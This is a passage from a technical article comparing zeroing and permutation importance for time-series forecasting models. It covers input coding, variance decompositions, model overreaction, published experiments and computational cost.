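If a pipeline standardises its inputs and fills gaps with zeros but has no mask, a zero can mean either an average reading or a missing one. For example, a weather station might tend to fail during storms, leaving runs of zeros in the temperature channel. Real temperatures almost never stay at exactly the mean for hours, so a network could learn that a run of zeros signals a storm. Zeroing the channel would then push every forecast towards storm-day demand, and the importance score would partly measure how unusual that demand is.

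### Flags, categories and the hour of day

For a binary input, a raw zero is one of the two values it can take. Setting the holiday flag to 0 codes every holiday as an ordinary day and leaves the ordinary days unchanged. Suppose 3 of the 62 test days are holidays, a holiday lowers demand by 600 MW, and the model's forecasts are perfect before the flag is zeroed. Zeroing it makes three forecasts 600 MW too high, which raises the mean absolute error by 29 MW.

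If the same column marked working days instead, setting it to zero would mark every day as a holiday. The model would miss by 600 MW on 59 days, and the score would be 571 MW. As with Celsius and kelvin, both codings give the same forecasts from the original inputs.

If the holiday flag is standardised and about 5% of the training days were holidays, zero stands for a day that is 5% holiday. In a linear model, zeroing the flag moves every forecast slightly and gives a score of about 55 MW under either coding. A neural network was trained only on the values for "holiday" and "not a holiday", so its response to a value in between is hard to predict.

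Forecasters often code the day of the week as seven channels, with a 1 in the channel for the current day and 0 in the others (one-hot coding). Zeroing only the Tuesday channel affects only Tuesdays, which then have no day marked. Zeroing all seven removes the day of the week from every case. Some software leaves out one channel because the other six determine it. If it leaves out Monday, six zeros mean Monday, so zeroing the group makes the model forecast every day as if it were a Monday.

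The sine and cosine channels for the hour should also be set to zero together. In real data their squares always add to 1, so a pair of zeros corresponds to no hour. Zeroing only the sine is worse in one respect, because it makes pairs of hours with the same cosine identical, such as 03:00 and 21:00. Unlike swapping values between cases, zeroing still changes these channels when every forecast starts at midnight.

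### Experiments with different constants

Most direct evidence on the choice of constant comes from classifiers, which assign a whole series to a category instead of forecasting its next values. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of network on each of four public datasets of single-channel series, 96 to 500 steps long. They used five methods to rate each time step's importance and evaluated the ratings by replacing steps.

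To grade a set of ratings, they replaced the steps 2% at a time until half the series was gone, once starting with the highest-rated steps and once with the lowest-rated. The grade is the average gap between the predicted probabilities in the two runs. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive grade means that replacing the highly rated steps lowered the predicted probability more. They compared six replacements, including zero, random noise and a local average, as well as a grid of constants from −2 to 2. The data were standardised, so a constant of 1 is one standard deviation above the mean.

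On the Wafer dataset, with ratings from a version of occlusion, the local average had a grade of 0.329 for the first network and zero had 0.138. For the second network, zero had the higher grade, at 0.278 compared with 0.058 for the local average. Noise had negative grades for both networks.

The choice of constant also mattered. The table shows scores for the ElectricDevices dataset, again with occlusion ratings, after Baer and colleagues subtracted a penalty for uneven results between categories.

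| Constant | ResNet | InceptionTime |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.054 | −0.114 |
| −1 | −0.005 | −0.021 |
| 0 | 0.226 | 0.162 |
| 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.078 | −0.005 |

A constant of 0.5 was often best on the two Ford datasets too, while the best constant on Wafer varied with the rating method. Negative constants mostly gave negative penalised grades. Baer and colleagues suggest that a network may associate a particular value with one category, so inserting that value confirms some predictions and overturns others. On one Ford dataset, replacements barely affected predictions for series in one category but often strongly affected those for series in the other.

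The four-case table shows the same unevenness, even though a forecaster has no categories. Inserting the mean barely raises the error in cases 2 and 3, whose outcomes are close to the resulting forecast, and inserting zero raises the error sixteen times as much in case 4 as in case 1. In a real model, measuring the rise in error separately for high-demand and low-demand days would reveal this unevenness.

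In the follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), Baer, Grau and colleagues used artificial data in which the informative steps were known. Each of the eight datasets had series of 150 steps, made of random noise plus one pattern: a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a trend. The two categories differed only in the pattern's strength or length. Baer and colleagues replaced steps with either zero, which was the mean after standardisation, or random noise.

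The choice between noise and zero could change the result drastically. For one network on the dataset with trends of different strength, switching from noise to zero raised the grade of the occlusion ratings from 0.273 to 0.627 in the category with the stronger trend, but lowered it from 0.199 to 0.027 in the other category.

Judging the ratings by replacement also gave different results from judging them by the known locations. By location, the ratings were better for the second category (the one with the stronger or longer pattern) in seven of the eight datasets, but by replacement they were better for the first category in six. Correlations between the two measures ranged only from −0.18 to 0.29. This disagreement weakens claims about where the information is more than claims about what the model relies on, since a network may use only the edges of a level shift.

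Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, tested 16 replacement strategies on three of the same datasets and counted how many predictions changed category. On one dataset, inserting zeros at single steps chosen by the KernelSHAP method changed 1,777 of 3,636 predictions, while inserting them over whole stretches changed 3,472. They recommend using several strategies. Their networks were heavily overfitted and were tested on training data, so the counts may not carry over to held-out cases.

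*TempShap* provides some evidence from forecasters too. It ranks individual readings in three kinds of forecasting network and checks the ranking by removing the top readings first. Its ranking beat a rival method's in 24 of 27 runs when the removed readings were replaced with training means, but the advantage did not persist when they were replaced with values predicted from the remaining inputs. A forecaster's ranking of inputs could be just as sensitive to the replacement, so a zeroing analysis is worth repeating with at least one other plausible constant.

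### Zeroing a gate instead of an input

Some networks have a built-in way to zero an input. In *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) forecast monthly deaths in armed conflicts with a network that multiplies each standardised input by a learned number called a gate. A gate cannot be negative, and a penalty during training pushes the gates of unhelpful inputs towards zero. To measure an input's importance, they force its gate to zero and leave the rest of the trained model unchanged.

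The gate multiplies a standardised input, so closing it gives the next layer the same zeros as setting the input to its mean. When forecasting, DynAttn normally standardises with data up to the forecast date, but the importance test uses a fixed standardisation over the entire series, including later months. The mean in the test is therefore slightly different from the one used in forecasting, and the test's baseline forecasts may differ from those the model would have issued at the time.

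Iacus and colleagues compute the relative rise in squared error at each forecast date and then average these rises:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}}\frac{\mathrm{SE}_\tau^{(-j)}-\mathrm{SE}_\tau}{\mathrm{SE}_\tau}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of forecast dates, and $\mathrm{SE}_\tau$ and $\mathrm{SE}_\tau^{(-j)}$ are the squared errors with gate $j$ open and closed. Dates with almost perfect forecasts can dominate this average. Suppose closing a gate raises the squared error from 1 to 3 in one month and lowers it from 10,000 to 9,000 in another. The relative changes are +200% and −10%, so the score is +95%, although the total squared error fell by about 10%. This could easily happen with conflict data, because many months have no deaths, and a forecast close to zero then has a tiny error. Dividing the average rise in squared error by the average original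 squared error would avoid this problem.

They score only the inputs with the largest 10% of gates, at most about 12 of the 123 inputs in the country-level model. An input with a small gate can still matter if the next layer gives it a large weight, and this selection would miss it.

For Rwanda, they report scores above 0.4 for four inputs: two measures of past violence that fade with time, deaths five months earlier, and the share of children with stunted growth. They interpret this as a 40% increase in squared error when the model loses one of these inputs. But in their country plots, they divide each score by that country's largest score. If the 0.4 comes from those plots, it means 40% of the top input's score, and the actual rise in error could be much smaller or larger.

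## Why the two scores differ on the same model

In the four-case example, shuffling the input gave an average score of 10, while replacing it with its mean gave 5. The model, data and error measure were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the replacement values. After a shuffle, the model still responds to the input, but to the wrong value in most cases, whereas a constant input can't make its predictions vary from case to case.

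For now, we assume that the inputs are independent, because this makes the arithmetic simplest. We also assume that zero represents each input's mean in the test data, unless we state another value.

### How shuffling adds variance

Take one case with outcome $y$, and let $z$ stand for the inputs that keep their original values. Repeated shuffling gives this case many different forecasts $f(x', z)$, one for each replacement value $x'$. Call their average $g(z)$. The miss after a shuffle then has two parts:

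$$y - f(x', z) = \big[y - g(z)\big] + \big[g(z) - f(x', z)\big]$$

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term. The first part is the same for every replacement value, and the second averages zero, so the cross term averages zero as well. That leaves the squared error of the averaged forecast plus the variance of the individual forecasts around it. Averaging over all cases and subtracting the original error gives

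$$\text{permutation importance} = A + V$$

where $A$ is the rise in error from using the averaged forecast $g(z)$ in place of the original one, and $V$ is the variance that the random replacements inject.

In the four-case example, the model forecasts 2x, so shuffling gives each case a forecast of 2, 4, 6 or 8. These forecasts have a mean of 5 and a variance of 5.

| Case | Outcome y | Squared error of the averaged forecast | Injected variance | Average squared error after shuffling |
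|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Mean | | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Replacing x with its mean of 2.5 also gives a forecast of 5 in every case, so the zeroing score contains only the first part, $A$. This holds because the model is linear. For a curved model, the forecast at the average input differs from the average of the forecasts, so the zeroing score no longer equals $A$.

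### The factor of two

Suppose a linear model gives a standardised input the coefficient β, and β is also the true effect. Losing the input raises the squared error by β², so $A$ = β². The shuffled forecasts also have a variance of β², so $V$ = β². Permutation importance is therefore 2β² and zeroing importance is β². The permutation score is twice the zeroing score for every input, so the two methods rank the inputs identically.

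Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, prove the permutation half of this result. For a linear model fitted by least squares, their Theorem 1 gives the expected score over all shuffles as 2β²S, where β is the fitted coefficient and S is the sum of the input's squared deviations from its mean. Their score sums the rise in error over the n cases, so dividing by n gives the average rise, which is 2β² for a standardised input. In the four-case example, β is 2 and S is 5, so the formula gives 2 × 4 × 5 = 40, or 10 per case, as before.

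The proof requires errors that average zero and are uncorrelated with every input, which least squares guarantees on the training data. On held-out days this is only approximately true, so the ratio between the two scores will be close to two but rarely exactly two.

Hooker and Mentch also ran a simulation with ten inputs whose true coefficients ranged from 0 to 1.5. When the inputs were independent, permutation scores ranked them in the order of their coefficients for linear models, random forests and small neural networks. Each input was spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives it a variance of 1/12. An input with a coefficient of 1 should therefore score about 0.17 when permuted and half that, about 0.08, when replaced with its mean. Replacing it with zero on its original scale, half a unit below the mean, would give 0.33, twice the permutation score.

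The factor of two also holds for nonlinear models. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that, with squared error and a model that predicts perfectly, an input's permutation importance is twice its "total index", a measure from the study of computer simulations. For independent inputs, the total index is the variance that remains in the output when every other input is fixed, which is $V$. If the model is nonlinear, though, the score from the averaged forecast is half the permutation score, and zeroing the input may give a different result.

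#### Averaging errors and averaging forecasts

Repeating the shuffle doesn't remove the injected variance. The standard procedure averages the errors from R shuffles, and each of those errors contains the full $V$. An analyst could instead average the R forecasts for each case and then measure the error once, which shrinks the injected variance to $V/R$. The score becomes

$$A + \frac{V}{R}$$

For a correct model, where $A = V$, the permutation score is $2V$ with one shuffle, $1.1V$ with ten and $1.02V$ with fifty. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) correct for this by multiplying the score by $R/(R + 1)$, where $R$ is the number of shuffles. This halves the score when there is only one shuffle. Their result uses replacements drawn from the conditional distribution, which is the same as the marginal distribution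 when the inputs are independent. The same researchers introduced the correction in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) to correct the bias from using a limited number of draws.

A reader who guesses wrongly which average the software took could therefore misread a published score by a factor of almost two. *Parameters Overshadowed by Price Lags* divides each score by the sum of all scores, which removes the factor when it is the same for every input.

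### Absolute error changes the ratio

Many forecasters report mean absolute error, for which the split into $A$ and $V$ doesn't hold. Shuffling still can't give a lower score than using the averaged forecast, because the absolute error of an average forecast is never larger than the average of the absolute errors.

If a linear model forecasts perfectly and an input with coefficient β is normally distributed with mean zero, zeroing that input produces errors the size of β times the input's value. Shuffling it produces errors the size of β times the difference between two independent values of the input. That difference has twice the variance of a single value, so the errors from shuffling are √2, or about 1.41, times as large on average.

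Real forecasts also have other errors, which move the ratio back towards two. The table assumes that one standard deviation of temperature changes demand by 100 MW and that the remaining error is normal and unrelated to temperature.

| Standard deviation of the remaining error (MW) | Permutation score (MW) | Zeroing score (MW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 113 | 80 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 58 | 33 | 1.77 |
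| 300 | 25 | 13 | 1.95 |

The ratio also depends on how an input's values are spread, so absolute error can change the ranking even for a correct linear model. In the holiday flag example, 3 of the 62 test days are holidays, the holiday effect is 600 MW and the forecasts are otherwise perfect. Inserting the flag's mean makes the forecast miss by 571 MW on each holiday and by 29 MW on each ordinary day. Shuffling makes it miss by either 600 MW or nothing, but a holiday loses its flag with a probability of 59/62, so the average miss is still 571 MW on a holiday and, by the same reasoning, 29 MW on an ordinary day. The flag's score is therefore 55 MW under both methods, and the ratio is exactly one.

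Now suppose temperature follows a normal distribution and changes demand by 60 MW per standard deviation.

| | Permutation score (MW) | Zeroing score (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 68 | 48 |
| Holiday flag | 55 | 55 |

Temperature ranks first by permutation and second by zeroing. With squared error, the holiday flag would rank first by both methods. Its permutation score would be about 33,200 MW², compared with 7,200 MW² for temperature, and zeroing would give half those values. A disagreement between the two rankings may therefore come from the error measure and the shape of an input's distribution, so it is not evidence that the network has learned something complicated.

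### Curved responses can reverse the ranking

Electricity demand often rises in both cold and hot weather because people heat or cool their homes. Suppose three test days have temperatures of 5, 15 and 25°C and demands of 5,600, 5,000 and 5,600 MW, and the model forecasts all three perfectly. Zeroing sets each temperature to the mean, 15°C, so the model then forecasts 5,000 MW for every day.

| Replacement | Forecast (MW) | Mean squared error (MW²) |
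|---|---|---|
| Averaged forecast over the three temperatures | 5,400 every day | 80,000 |
| Shuffled temperature | 5,600 or 5,000 | 160,000 |
| Mean temperature | 5,000 every day | 240,000 |

The shuffled score is twice the score of the averaged forecast, as the theory predicts, but the zeroing score is higher than both. Inserting 15°C removes the variation in the forecasts, which adds 80,000 MW² to the score, and makes them 400 MW too low on average, which adds another 400² = 160,000 MW².

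For any correct model with independent inputs, the two scores under squared error are

$$\text{permutation} = 2V, \qquad \text{zeroing} = V + B$$

where $B$ is the average squared difference between the forecast at zero and the averaged forecast. A linear model with a standardised input has $B = 0$. In a curved model, $B$ can be any size, depending on what the network forecasts at that one value.

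This can reverse a ranking. Let the model be

$$f = 1.6\,x_1 + x_2^2$$

where both inputs are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, and let the forecasts be perfect. The first term has a variance of 1.6² = 2.56 and averages zero. The second has a variance of 2 and averages 1, but zeroing $x_2$ sets it to 0, so $B = 1$.

| | V | B | Permutation (2V) | Zeroing (V + B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
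| $x_1$ | 2.56 | 0 | 5.12 | 2.56 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Permutation ranks $x_1$ first, with 56% of the total importance, but zeroing ranks $x_2$ first and gives $x_1$ 46%. Both sets of scores are accurate. They differ because permutation scores depend on how much the forecast varies across ordinary values of the input, while zeroing scores also depend on how unusual the forecast is at the input's mean.

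An analyst can detect this effect by recording the average forecast as well as the error. If zeroing temperature lowers the average demand forecast by 400 MW, that shift accounts for part of the zeroing score. When the shift is the same in every case, subtracting its square from the score leaves $V$, which in the three-day example is 240,000 − 160,000 = 80,000 MW². If the effect of temperature depends on the hour or the season, the shift will vary between cases, and this correction removes only part of its contribution to the score.

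The two formulas also provide a rough check on the model. Since $B$ can't be negative, a correct model's zeroing score is at least half its permutation score. If the zeroing score is clearly lower than that, and chance or correlated inputs don't explain it, the model is probably using the input badly.

### When the model overreacts

Suppose demand rises by 1 unit for each standard deviation of temperature, but the model has learned a coefficient of 2.5, perhaps because it was trained on a few unusual months or because buildings have become better insulated since it was trained. Assume the model makes no other errors.

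With the original temperatures, the forecast misses by 1.5 units per standard deviation, so the mean squared error is 2.25. Zeroing the temperature removes the exaggerated response and leaves an error of 1. The zeroing score is 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, so the forecasts improve without the input. Shuffling keeps the full response but matches it to the wrong days. The error becomes 1 + 2.5² = 7.25, and the permutation score is 7.25 − 2.25 = +5.

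The decomposition explains the change of sign. The averaged forecast lowers the error by 1.25, and the random replacements inject a variance of 6.25. If β is the true coefficient and $b$ is the model's, then

$$\text{permutation} = 2\beta b, \qquad \text{zeroing} = 2\beta b - b^2$$

With a true coefficient of 1, the scores are:

| Model's coefficient | Permutation | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1 | −1.25 |
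| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 5 | −1.25 |

The permutation score keeps rising as the model exaggerates the effect, and is negative only when the coefficient has the wrong sign. The zeroing score is highest at the correct coefficient and falls to zero when the model doubles the true effect. So a high permutation score confirms that the model relies on the input, but not that it uses the input well. A negative zeroing score alone doesn't mean that the input is useless. In this example, temperature would explain demand perfectly if the model responded to it less strongly.

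The permutation score and the injected variance together show how much less strongly. An analyst who keeps the forecasts from each shuffle can compute their variance within each case and average it over the cases to get $V$. With squared error and independent inputs, the model would forecast best if someone multiplied its response to the input by

$$\frac{\text{permutation importance}}{2V}$$

Here that is 5/(2 × 6.25) = 0.4, which scales the coefficient of 2.5 back to 1. A value near 1 means the response is about the right size, and a value well below 1 means the model overreacts. The same calculation works for curved models, where the response is the difference between the original forecast and the averaged one. The estimate will be noisy on 62 days, so it needs the same block bootstrap as the scores.

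Overreaction is a realistic concern for trained forecasters. Meyer and colleagues ran t0-alpha, the smaller of their two pretrained networks, with and without known-future covariates on 30 forecasting tasks. The covariates made the forecasts worse on 11 tasks, by up to 15% on 15-minute electricity data with weather covariates. They improved the forecasts on the other 19, and the average gain was substantial. Removing a covariate differs from zeroing it, but the results on these 11 tasks resemble a negative zeroing score because the model forecasts better without information that it uses. Meyer and colleagues say that using noisy or uninformative covariates selectively remains a challenge.

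### Scrambling and dropping covariates in t0

The same researchers' experiment on German day-ahead electricity prices, mentioned earlier, went into more detail. They left the price history unchanged and altered the two covariates, the grid operator's forecasts of load and of combined solar and wind generation, in three ways:

- They shifted both covariates in time by up to 64 hours in either direction.
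- They put the hours of each covariate into a random order, using a separate order for each one.
- They dropped both covariates from the input.

Meyer and colleagues measured accuracy with a quantile loss, which scores forecasts of several points in the price distribution instead of a single value. The intact covariates cut this loss by 51%, so dropping them roughly doubled it. Shifting them by 16 hours also roughly doubled the loss, so badly aligned covariates were about as unhelpful as none. The loss rose smoothly as the shift grew. They conclude that the model depends on how each hour of the covariates lines up with the price, not just on having the covariates.

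Randomly ordered covariates still gave better forecasts than no covariates, which is the opposite of what the decomposition suggests. A model that forecasts as well as possible without an input should do worse when it receives random values and treats them as real, because they add variance.

Scrambling might do little harm partly because t0 can adapt to its inputs. A network trained on a single dataset learns a fixed relationship between load and price, whereas a pretrained network such as t0 has to infer the relationship from the history in each window. The scrambling covered the history as well as the hours ahead, so the history contained evidence that the covariates no longer matched the price. The training data also included decoy covariates unrelated to the forecast series, so the model may have learned to ignore such inputs. Scrambling only the hours ahead would be a harsher test,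 because the covariates would still look reliable in the history.

This could explain why scrambled covariates were no worse than none, but not why they were better. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the scrambled values still carry information about the general level. This is possible, but t0 standardises each known-future covariate over the whole span before the network receives it, so a high-load period and a low-load period both have a mean of zero, whatever the order of the hours. Standardising does preserve the shape of the distribution, such as whether a few very windy hours stand out from the rest. The network may also forecast this series less well without covariates. Inserting a constant series, or covariates from another period, would help to separate these explanations.

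The experiment is evidence that the choice of replacement matters in a modern forecaster, but it does not test either score in its standard form. Dropping a covariate removes its row from the network's input, while zeroing leaves a flat row that the network can still process. The scrambling reordered hours within one series, while ordinary permutation importance swaps whole series between cases. The result also comes from a single task, so "scrambled" and "dropped" could rank differently for another market.

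### Direct comparisons are rare

The earliest large benchmark to run both methods on time series used classifiers. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built 70 artificial datasets in which they knew where the useful information was. Each series had 50 channels and 50 time steps, and the networks sorted each series into one of two categories. They tested recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks with about ten methods for rating inputs, including replacing them with a baseline value ("feature ablation") and shuffling them within a batch of cases ("feature permutation").

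Ismail and colleagues found no clear difference in quality between the methods. Many were close to a random ranking, and the type of network affected the results more than the choice of method. The methods often found the right time steps but rated nearly all channels at those steps as important. This is a reason for caution about rating individual readings (2,500 per series here) more than about scoring whole channels. The study also measured the change in the network's output, not the rise in its error. Such a score doesn't use the true outcome, so it can't become negative when a model overreacts.

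In *WinTSR*, Islam and Fox (2025) trained five types of network to forecast electricity use and road traffic for the next 24 hours from the previous 96, and compared 11 methods for rating the importance of individual readings. To test each method, they masked its highest-rated readings, from 5% to 15% of the total, and measured how much the forecast changed. They then masked all the other readings instead. A good method should produce a large change in the first test and a small one in the second.

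Ablation beat permutation in both tests for all five networks on both datasets. Among the 11 methods, ablation ranked second on both datasets, while permutation ranked tenth on electricity and seventh on traffic. With the most accurate network on the electricity data, masking the readings that ablation rated highest changed the forecast by 10.7 on the paper's scale, compared with 7.0 for the readings that permutation rated highest.

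Islam and Fox filled masked readings with random draws from a normal distribution, not with zeros, so their ablation added variance just as shuffling does. The grading may also have favoured ablation if it used the same kind of random values, as their description suggests, because ablation had rated each reading by the effect of such values. Ablation's better result therefore shows that two kinds of random replacement can rank readings differently, but it is little evidence of how replacing readings with zero or another constant compares with shuffling them.

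*TempShap* measures importance in forecasting models with Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs. It normally replaces removed readings with their training mean. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with random draws from each input's marginal distribution, using three types of network on weather, transformer-temperature and exchange-rate data. The average position of the important readings in the 24-step window moved by at most 1.4 steps, with a median of 0.3, and the top-ranked input stayed the same in all nine combinations of network and dataset.

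That is encouraging for anyone who wants to know only which input matters most and roughly when. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the ranking, because the check doesn't cover the order of the lower-ranked inputs or the size of their scores. Doubling every score, for example, would leave both the average position and the top input unchanged. Three of the nine models were also linear, so curvature could not have caused a reversal in them.

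Most applied forecasting studies use only one of the two methods. *Parameters Overshadowed by Price Lags* and *Deep Learning Multi-Horizon Irradiance Nowcasting* report permutation scores, while Iacus and colleagues close gates, which is a form of zeroing. *A Multi-Timestep LSTM Ensemble regressor for Enhanced Short-Term Runoff Prediction* (2026), which forecasts river flow, compares permutation with rankings based on the network's gradients and weights, but not with zeroing. It also describes permutation importance as removing each input in turn, which fits zeroing at least as well. Readers can't safely compare the size of scores across such studies, because a 20% rise in squared error after shuffling corresponds to a 10% rise after zeroing in a correct linear model, and to a different figure if the response is curved.

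*FORTE* (2026) describes a system that Pinterest routinely uses to score the inputs of its recommendation models, both by inserting fixed "null" values and by shuffling values within a batch. Before permanently removing an input, Pinterest tests the change on live users, because neither score establishes what would happen without that input.

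## What each method costs to run

Zeroing and permutation both reuse a trained model, so nearly all of their cost is the cost of making forecasts. A convenient unit is the pass, meaning one run of the model over every test case. Both methods need one pass with the original inputs. Zeroing then needs one more pass per input, while permutation needs one per shuffle of each input. With $p$ inputs and $R$ shuffles of each, the totals are

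$$\text{zeroing} = p + 1, \qquad \text{permutation} = pR + 1$$

For the five-channel demand model, zeroing takes 6 passes and permutation with ten shuffles takes 51. The table gives the figures for a forecaster with 40 channels, assuming ten shuffles and ten seconds per pass.

| What the analyst scores | Scores | Zeroing | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each channel | 40 | 41 passes (7 minutes) | 401 passes (67 minutes) |
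| Eight stretches of lags in each channel | 320 | 321 passes (54 minutes) | 3,201 passes (9 hours) |
| Each pair of channels | 780 | 781 passes (2 hours) | 7,801 passes (22 hours) |

Dividing the inputs into smaller groups requires more passes through the model. Each pass produces a forecast for every case and every hour ahead, so an analyst can break down the errors by lead time, season or level of demand without running the model again.

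Software defaults can unexpectedly increase the amount of computation. Captum's *Feature Permutation*, a tool for networks written in PyTorch, treats every number in the input as a separate feature unless the analyst groups them. For the demand model, it would compute 840 scores instead of five. Captum also has a function that returns the number of model calls, which is worth checking before a long run.

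### The cost of refitting

Refitting, which measures how well a new model does without the input, usually takes far more computation than permutation. Suppose the training set is ten times the size of the test set, training goes through it 100 times, and each training case takes three times as much work as a forecast because the computer must also adjust the network's weights. One training run then takes as much work as 10 × 100 × 3 = 3,000 passes through the test set. Refitting once for each of 40 inputs takes as much work as 120,000 passes, about 300 times as many as permutation. At ten seconds per pass, refitting takes about two weeks and permutation takes 67 minutes.

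A network's accuracy also varies with its random starting weights, so a single refit per input may not be enough. Training the full model and all 40 reduced models from five random seeds each would take 615,000 passes, or 71 days.

The gap in running time between replacing inputs and retraining is narrower for models that train quickly. In *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026) timed a fast classifier called Hydra on six datasets. They divided each series into 20 stretches and replaced one at a time with the same stretch of an average series, which is similar to zeroing. Training took between 0.3 and 3.3 minutes, and the replacements took between 0.04 and 6.5 minutes. On the dataset with the longest series, the replacements took longer than training (6.5 minutes against 2.5), but retraining once for each stretch would still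 have taken about 50 minutes. They kept the replacement times short by using at most 100 cases from each category. Sampling Shapley values on the same cases took roughly 25 times as long as the replacements.

### How many shuffles to run

If the scores from single shuffles have a standard deviation of $s$, the average of $R$ shuffles has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{R}$. In the four-case example, the 24 possible orders give scores with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5.8. Averaging ten random shuffles reduces the standard deviation to 1.8, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.6. Dorador (2025) reports in *One Permutation Is All You Need* that the usual practice is to use ten or more shuffles, and sometimes 50 or 100.

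Large test sets need fewer shuffles because each shuffle already averages over many cases. Suppose the input adds its own separate contribution to the forecast, and the model's errors are uncorrelated with that contribution. With squared error, the shuffling noise as a fraction of the score is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \sigma_e^2/\sigma_c^2}{R\,(n-1)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases, $\sigma_c$ the standard deviation of the input's contribution, and $\sigma_e$ that of the model's original errors. For an otherwise perfect forecaster and 62 test days, the noise is 13% of the score with one shuffle and 4% with ten. With 6,200 days, one shuffle is enough to bring it down to 1.3%. Weak inputs have noisier scores relative to their size. If an input's contribution is only a third as large as the remaining errors, the noise with 62 days is 40% for one shuffle and 13% for ten.

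Since $R$ and $n$ appear almost as a product, one shuffle of 620 days takes as much computation as ten shuffles of 62 days and has about the same shuffling noise. But the longer test period reduces the error from having a limited sample of days. In the earlier example, the temperature score of 95 MW had a standard error of 28 MW, which would fall to about 9 MW with ten times as many similar days. A forecaster with only two months of unseen data can't add those days. *FORTE* argues that, for Pinterest's system, extra computation may be better used on more data than on more shuffles, because one shuffle is already correct on average and the variance between shuffles falls at least in proportion to $1/n$.

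A simulation supports giving priority to the number of cases over the number of shuffles. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) used the formula that generated their artificial data as the model, so training added no variation. They computed permutation scores on 100 fresh datasets for each combination of number of cases and number of shuffles. The scores' standard deviation fell as the number of cases grew but hardly changed with the number of shuffles.

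The two sources of error combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the temperature score varies by 12 MW between shuffles and the limited sample of days contributes 28 MW, the total is:

| Shuffles | Shuffling noise (MW) | Total standard error (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 30.5 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 28.3 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 28.0 |

Going from ten shuffles to a hundred takes ten times as much computation but barely changes the total error. A practical way to choose $R$ is to run about five shuffles, estimate $s$, and add shuffles until $s/\sqrt{R}$ is below a quarter of the sampling error. Here that target is 7 MW, which takes only three shuffles. If two inputs have similar scores, the day-by-day comparison described earlier often has a smaller sampling error, so more shuffles may help separate them. The analyst can run the extra shuffles for only those two inputs.

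Scores based on rare events need more shuffles because the noise depends on the number of events, not the number of test days. Suppose a model detects all ten storms in a test set, and shuffling an input gives each storm an even chance of being missed. The share missed averages 50% but varies by about 16 percentage points between shuffles. Averaging 100 shuffles reduces this variation to 1.6 points, though the score still describes only those ten storms. A test set with 1,000 storms would achieve the same precision with one shuffle.

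Explanations of a single prediction are an extreme case, since they don't average over test cases. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) measured the random variation in a related replacement score across six datasets and six models. The variation was 25% of the importance with ten replacement values, 8% with 100 and 3% with 500, which closely follows the square-root rule.

Zeroing involves no random shuffling, so one run per input is normally enough, although the result still has error from the limited sample of days. Forecasting models that generate random samples are an exception, because their output can change even when the inputs don't. Using the same random seed for the original and altered inputs removes much of that variation from the comparison.

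### Using every pair, or one fixed order

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed an estimator that removes shuffling noise from permutation importance by giving each case the input value of every other case in turn. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) writes out the resulting average error, which in the notation used here is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} L\big(y_i,\, f(x_k^{(j)}, x_i^{(-j)})\big)$$

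where input $j$ comes from case $k$ and everything else from case $i$. The four-case example has 12 such pairs, with an average squared error of 13.3. This is higher than the average of 10 over all shuffles, because random shuffles sometimes leave a case with its own value. The ratio between the two scores is $n/(n-1)$, so the difference is less than 2% with 62 days. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (2022) rescales ordinary permutation scores to remove this bias.

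Each input needs $n(n-1)$ forecasts, or $n-1$ passes through the $n$ cases, so the computation grows with the square of the number of cases. For 40 inputs, 62 cases require 2,441 passes. With 10,000 cases, the total is 399,961 passes, which is more than three times the computation needed for refitting in the example above. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* calls the calculation computationally prohibitive and approximates it with repeated random shuffles.

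Inputs with few distinct values take much less computation. If the holiday flag had one value per case, an analyst could run one pass with every flag set to 0 and another with every flag set to 1. Those two passes would give the forecasts for all possible pairs, and a weighted average of their errors would give the exact score. The day of the week would need seven passes.

Dorador replaces the random shuffles with one fixed reordering. The method ranks the cases by the input's value and gives each case the value half the ranking away from its own, so the values 1, 2, 3, 4 become 3, 4, 1, 2. This takes one pass per input and has no shuffling noise, but it changes what the score measures. In the four-case example, the squared-error score is 16 instead of 10 because no case receives a value close to its own.

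Dorador's own score is the average absolute change in the forecast, scaled so that the scores for all inputs sum to one. This scaling doesn't fully cancel the inflation, because the inflation varies with how each input's values are spread. In a linear model, the fixed order raises the unscaled score by about 50% for evenly spread values and 41% for normally distributed ones, but by only 5% for a flag that marks 3 days in 62. The flag's scaled score therefore falls relative to the others.

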